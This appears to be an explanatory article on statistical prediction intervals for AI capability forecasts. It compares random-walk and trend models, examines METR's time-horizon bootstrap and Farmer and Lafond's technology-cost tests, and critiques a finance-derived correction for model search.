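If a random walk is measured with errors as large as its shocks, successive measured changes have a correlation of −1/3 and three times the variance of the shocks. Putting the standard deviation of these changes into the random-walk formula therefore makes a long-range interval about 1.7 times too wide on the log scale.

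The data may not be enough to tell whether a series is a random walk or follows a line, so it helps to compare the consequences of choosing wrongly. If the series is a random walk with shocks of 0.1, the residuals around a fitted line have a standard deviation of about 0.12, and the line's formula gives a 95% range of a factor of 2.0 at eight quarters. But the line's actual errors are more than two and a half times as large as the formula assumes, so the range contains the outcome only slightly more than half the time. If the series follows a line with residuals of 0.1, the random-walk formula gives a range of about a factor of nine either way, when a factor of 2.2 would have been enough for the same forecast. An interval that wide is nearly useless, but it doesn't understate the risk.

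For forecasts more than a year ahead, the random walk is therefore the safer default unless the changes clearly reverse each other. An analyst who prefers the line should show the ranges from both models.

Smoothing the series first makes either formula worse. Suppose the 21 points follow a line with a residual standard deviation of 0.1, and the analyst fits the line to their centred five-point averages. Averaging shrinks the residuals, and the fitted line follows some of the remaining noise because neighbouring averages share most of it. The residual standard deviation drops to about 0.034. The usual formula then gives a range of 1.2 times either way, and the unsmoothed outcome falls inside it about half the time. On a random walk, smoothing cuts the 4.5 to about 2.

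### A test on technology costs

Other technologies provide some evidence on which formula to trust. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested the random-walk formula on the costs of products such as transistors, solar panels, polyethylene and beer. They collected series for 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. Many series had only 15 or 20 yearly values, too few for a standard test to distinguish a random walk from a fixed trend.

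The random-walk formula let Farmer and Lafond pool these short series. Each technology has its own drift and typical shock, but dividing a forecast error by the estimated shock size puts all the errors on one scale. Going through the historical data one year at a time, they estimated the drift and shock size from the latest five changes and forecast up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 errors. Because those errors overlap heavily, Farmer and Lafond simulated the whole dataset thousands of times to find out how much chance alone could change the results.

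Errors grew with the forecast horizon in the way the formula implies, but the average squared error was about twice as large as predicted. The simulations clearly ruled out chance as the explanation. A better match came from letting part of each shock carry over into the next year:

$$y_t-y_{t-1}=\mu+v_t+\theta v_{t-1}$$

When $\theta$ is 0.63, neighbouring changes have a correlation of 0.45, and the predicted errors matched the observed ones at nearly every horizon up to 20 years. In the worked example, using this $\theta$ would widen the eight-quarter range from a factor of 4.5 in either direction to a factor of about 7.5.

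Farmer and Lafond chose a $\theta$ of 0.63 because it matched the forecast errors, so the agreement isn't an independent test, although this single value had to fit 20 horizons at once. When they estimated $\theta$ directly from each series, the average was only 0.27 after they left out eight series with extreme estimates. Many of their yearly costs are averages over the year, and averaging a continuous random walk by year produces a $\theta$ of 0.27 without any carry-over in the technology itself. This averaging could explain the direct estimates, but not the 0.63 needed to match the forecast errors.

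Forecasts improved as the fitting window grew from four changes to 16, with no sign that older data made them worse. Beyond about 11 years, progress tended to be slower than forecast. The technologies were also chosen with hindsight, since a forecaster in 1970 could not have known which costs would fall significantly by the end of the series.

These results concern costs, and applying them to AI capability is a guess. In the data, technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. The typical yearly shock, in natural logarithms, was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. METR's horizons grew by a factor of about 3.4 a year between 2019 and 2025, a rate of 1.22. If they followed the same rule, a typical yearly shock would be 0.95, or 1.4 doublings, and the 95% range for a two-year forecast would run from about one-twentieth of the central forecast to 20 times it.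 This extrapolates the rule beyond the fastest technology in the sample, DNA sequencing, whose rate was 0.84.

### What METR's bootstrap covers

METR's published interval is far narrower because it answers a different question. Kwa and colleagues estimated the uncertainty in their trend with a bootstrap, which repeats an analysis on resampled data:

1. Draw task families at random, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
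2. Draw tasks within each chosen family in the same way, then runs within each task.
3. Recompute every model's horizon and refit the line.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the doubling times.

Drawing whole task families first makes sense because similar tasks tend to be easy or hard for the same models. Errors that all models share hardly affect the slope, so the interval for the 207-day doubling time is fairly narrow, from 166 to 240 days.

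That interval fails as a prediction interval within ten months. o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025, and doubling times of 166 and 240 days from that point give a range of 4.3 to 6.3 hours for February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours that month, 1.3 doublings above the central forecast. If shocks were as large as those estimated for technology costs, a miss of that size would be only about one standard deviation.

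The bootstrap for the doubling time keeps the same models in every sample, so it doesn't account for how the slope might change with a different set of releases. When Kwa and colleagues forecast the date of a one-month horizon, they did resample the models. They also added noise to the human task times and varied the task weighting and a setting in the success curves. The resulting 80% interval was about two years wide, centred on mid-2029, though the paper gives its end as mid-2031 in the introduction and mid-2030 in the discussion. Using only the seven frontier models from 2024 and 2025 moved the forecast to 2027 or even late 2026, so the choice of period mattered about as much as all the factors varied to produce the interval.

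Resampling models also assumes that their departures from the trend are independent. If they instead follow a random walk, the usual standard error of a slope fitted to 12 evenly spaced points is about a quarter of what it should be, and resampling the points doesn't correct this.

Kwa and colleagues attribute most of their uncertainty to future changes in the trend and to whether results on their tasks carry over to real work, neither of which their interval includes. They considered a wide interval appropriate for a long-term forecast but did not model those factors because they were outside the paper's scope.

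### Allowing for the search over curves

When an analyst tries several curves and start dates and keeps the best fit, the residuals will usually be too small, because part of the good fit is luck. An interval computed as though the chosen curve had been the only candidate doesn't account for that luck.

One remedy is to repeat the whole search on simulated series, as in the test for a break, and record the error of each resulting forecast. If the simulated process matches the one that produced the real data, this shows how much the search adds to the error.

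Another is to average over the candidates instead of choosing one. If curve $k$ has weight $w_k$, forecast $f_k$ and error variance $V_k$, the combined forecast is $\bar f=\sum_k w_kf_k$ and its variance is

$$V=\sum_k w_k\left[V_k+(f_k-\bar f)^2\right]$$

The second term adds the disagreement between the curves, which can be large. METR's January 2026 fits, which start in 2019, 2023 and 2024, imply 3.7, 5.6 and 8.2 doublings over two years. With equal weights, the standard deviation between them is 1.9 doublings. The published interval for the doubling time since 2023, 107 to 161 days, corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.6 doublings over the same two years. If the other two fits were equally uncertain, the choice of start date would account for about nine tenths of the combined variance, before any allowance for future shocks.

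The analyst should average the curves' probability distributions, not the endpoints of their intervals. If one curve gives a range of 9 to 11 and another gives 19 to 21, averaging the endpoints produces 14 to 16, a range that is very unlikely under either curve.

The weak point of averaging several curves is the choice of weights. They are often set proportional to $e^{-\text{BIC}/2}$, which gives the ECI's bent line 85% and its straight line 15%. But when two curves fit the past equally well, as an exponential and an early sigmoid often do, they keep whatever weights the analyst started with. The average also leaves out any curve that nobody thought of.

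### A correction borrowed from finance

*The Validation Crisis* (Saks, 2026), a self-published book, instead proposes widening the intervals around AI forecasts according to how many alternatives the forecaster may have tried. Saks builds algorithmic trading systems, and his method adapts a standard precaution from that field.

Traders measure a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, the average return above that of a safe investment divided by the volatility of that excess return. Someone who tests many worthless strategies will find one with a high ratio by luck, and the expected best ratio grows roughly with $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ for $N$ attempts. The deflated Sharpe ratio, which David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado published in 2014, is the probability that a strategy's true ratio exceeds the best ratio expected from luck alone in $N$ attempts. Saks calls one minus this probability $d$ and uses it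 to widen a forecast's interval.

Before computing anything, Saks predicted that the correction would widen the interval around a well-known forecast by a factor of at least 2.3. That forecast, in Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, extrapolates trends in compute and algorithms to AI that can do a researcher's work by 2027. The interval widened by a factor of only 1.285. Saks reports his failed prediction prominently and blames his own overconfidence, not the method.

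A simpler explanation is that no inputs to his formula could have produced 2.3. In his worked examples, the corrected interval is exactly $1+d$ times as wide as the original, and $d$ is a probability, so the factor can't exceed 2. A fuller version also allows for regulatory delays before AI is deployed, though these affect when people use a capability, not when it exists. That version gave 1.54 for Aschenbrenner and between 1.53 and 2.02 for three forecasts by Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson.

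The 1.285 also depends heavily on inputs that Saks had to assume. Aschenbrenner gave no interval, so Saks constructed one from 2025 to 2029. He set the forecast's equivalent of a Sharpe ratio to 2.5, the value from his own made-up example, and the number of observations to 12. For $N$ he took 36, the geometric mean of a low estimate of 7 and a high one of 189. Changing one input at a time in his formula gives:

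| Number of alternatives, $N$ | Assumed Sharpe equivalent | Interval widens by |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2.5 | 1.03 times |
| 36 | 2.5 | 1.285 times |
| 189 | 2.5 | 1.66 times |
| 36 | 2.0 | 1.61 times |

The finance formula needs a long run of independent returns from a stable process, a known number of attempts and an agreed measure of performance. AI series meet none of these conditions because their growth rates change, successive models share methods and data, forecasters rarely record which curves they tried, and nothing in a capability trend corresponds naturally to a Sharpe ratio. Saks acknowledges all three problems and labels his results speculative.

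The direction of the correction is also questionable. In his examples, only the late end of the interval moves. A one-sided correction makes sense for a trader, who always prefers the highest return, but a forecaster who tries many curves isn't necessarily looking for the earliest date.

Averaging over curves handles the same problem better because it uses the variants' actual forecasts rather than only their number. If 36 reasonable variants all point to 2027, choosing among them did no harm, but if they range from 2026 to 2045, a factor of 1.285 is far too small. Saks's concern still applies to published forecasts whose alternatives nobody recorded, though a reader would learn more by running a few alternatives than by estimating $N$.

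### Intervals from past forecast errors

Basing the interval on past forecast errors avoids many of these assumptions. An analyst runs an expanding-window test of the method, collects its errors at the required horizon and uses their spread as the interval. Those errors already reflect measurement noise, a poorly chosen curve and any breaks in the test period, so the analyst doesn't have to model each one separately. In-sample residuals are a poor substitute. Farmer and Lafond cite earlier studies in which intervals based on these residuals were too narrow.

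An interval based on past forecast errors needs many independent errors. If the next error comes from the same distribution as $m$ past ones, the chance that it will be larger than all of them is $1/(m+1)$, so a 95% interval requires at least 19 independent errors. Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves had at most four separate six-month periods for any measure, so even an interval as wide as the largest error would be at most an 80% interval.

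Overlapping test periods don't solve this. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), the successor to Farmer and Lafond's study, notes that its forecast errors for a single technology are not independent.

An analyst could get around this by dividing the errors in each of several AI series by that series' typical shock and pooling the results, as Farmer and Lafond did with costs. But their technologies ranged from chemicals to food, whereas METR's horizons, the ECI and most benchmark indices track many of the same models, so one surprising release would produce an error in all of them. The shortage of resolved forecasts that Sarma and colleagues describe limits this method more than it limits any other.

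For now, past errors are more useful for checking an interval than for constructing one. An analyst can compute a random-walk interval at each past cutoff and count how many later results fall inside. Four hits out of four wouldn't prove that a 95% interval is wide enough, because an interval with only 50% coverage would contain all four results one time in 16. Two misses out of four would be strong evidence that the interval is too narrow, since a true 95% interval would miss at least twice only about 1.4% of the time.
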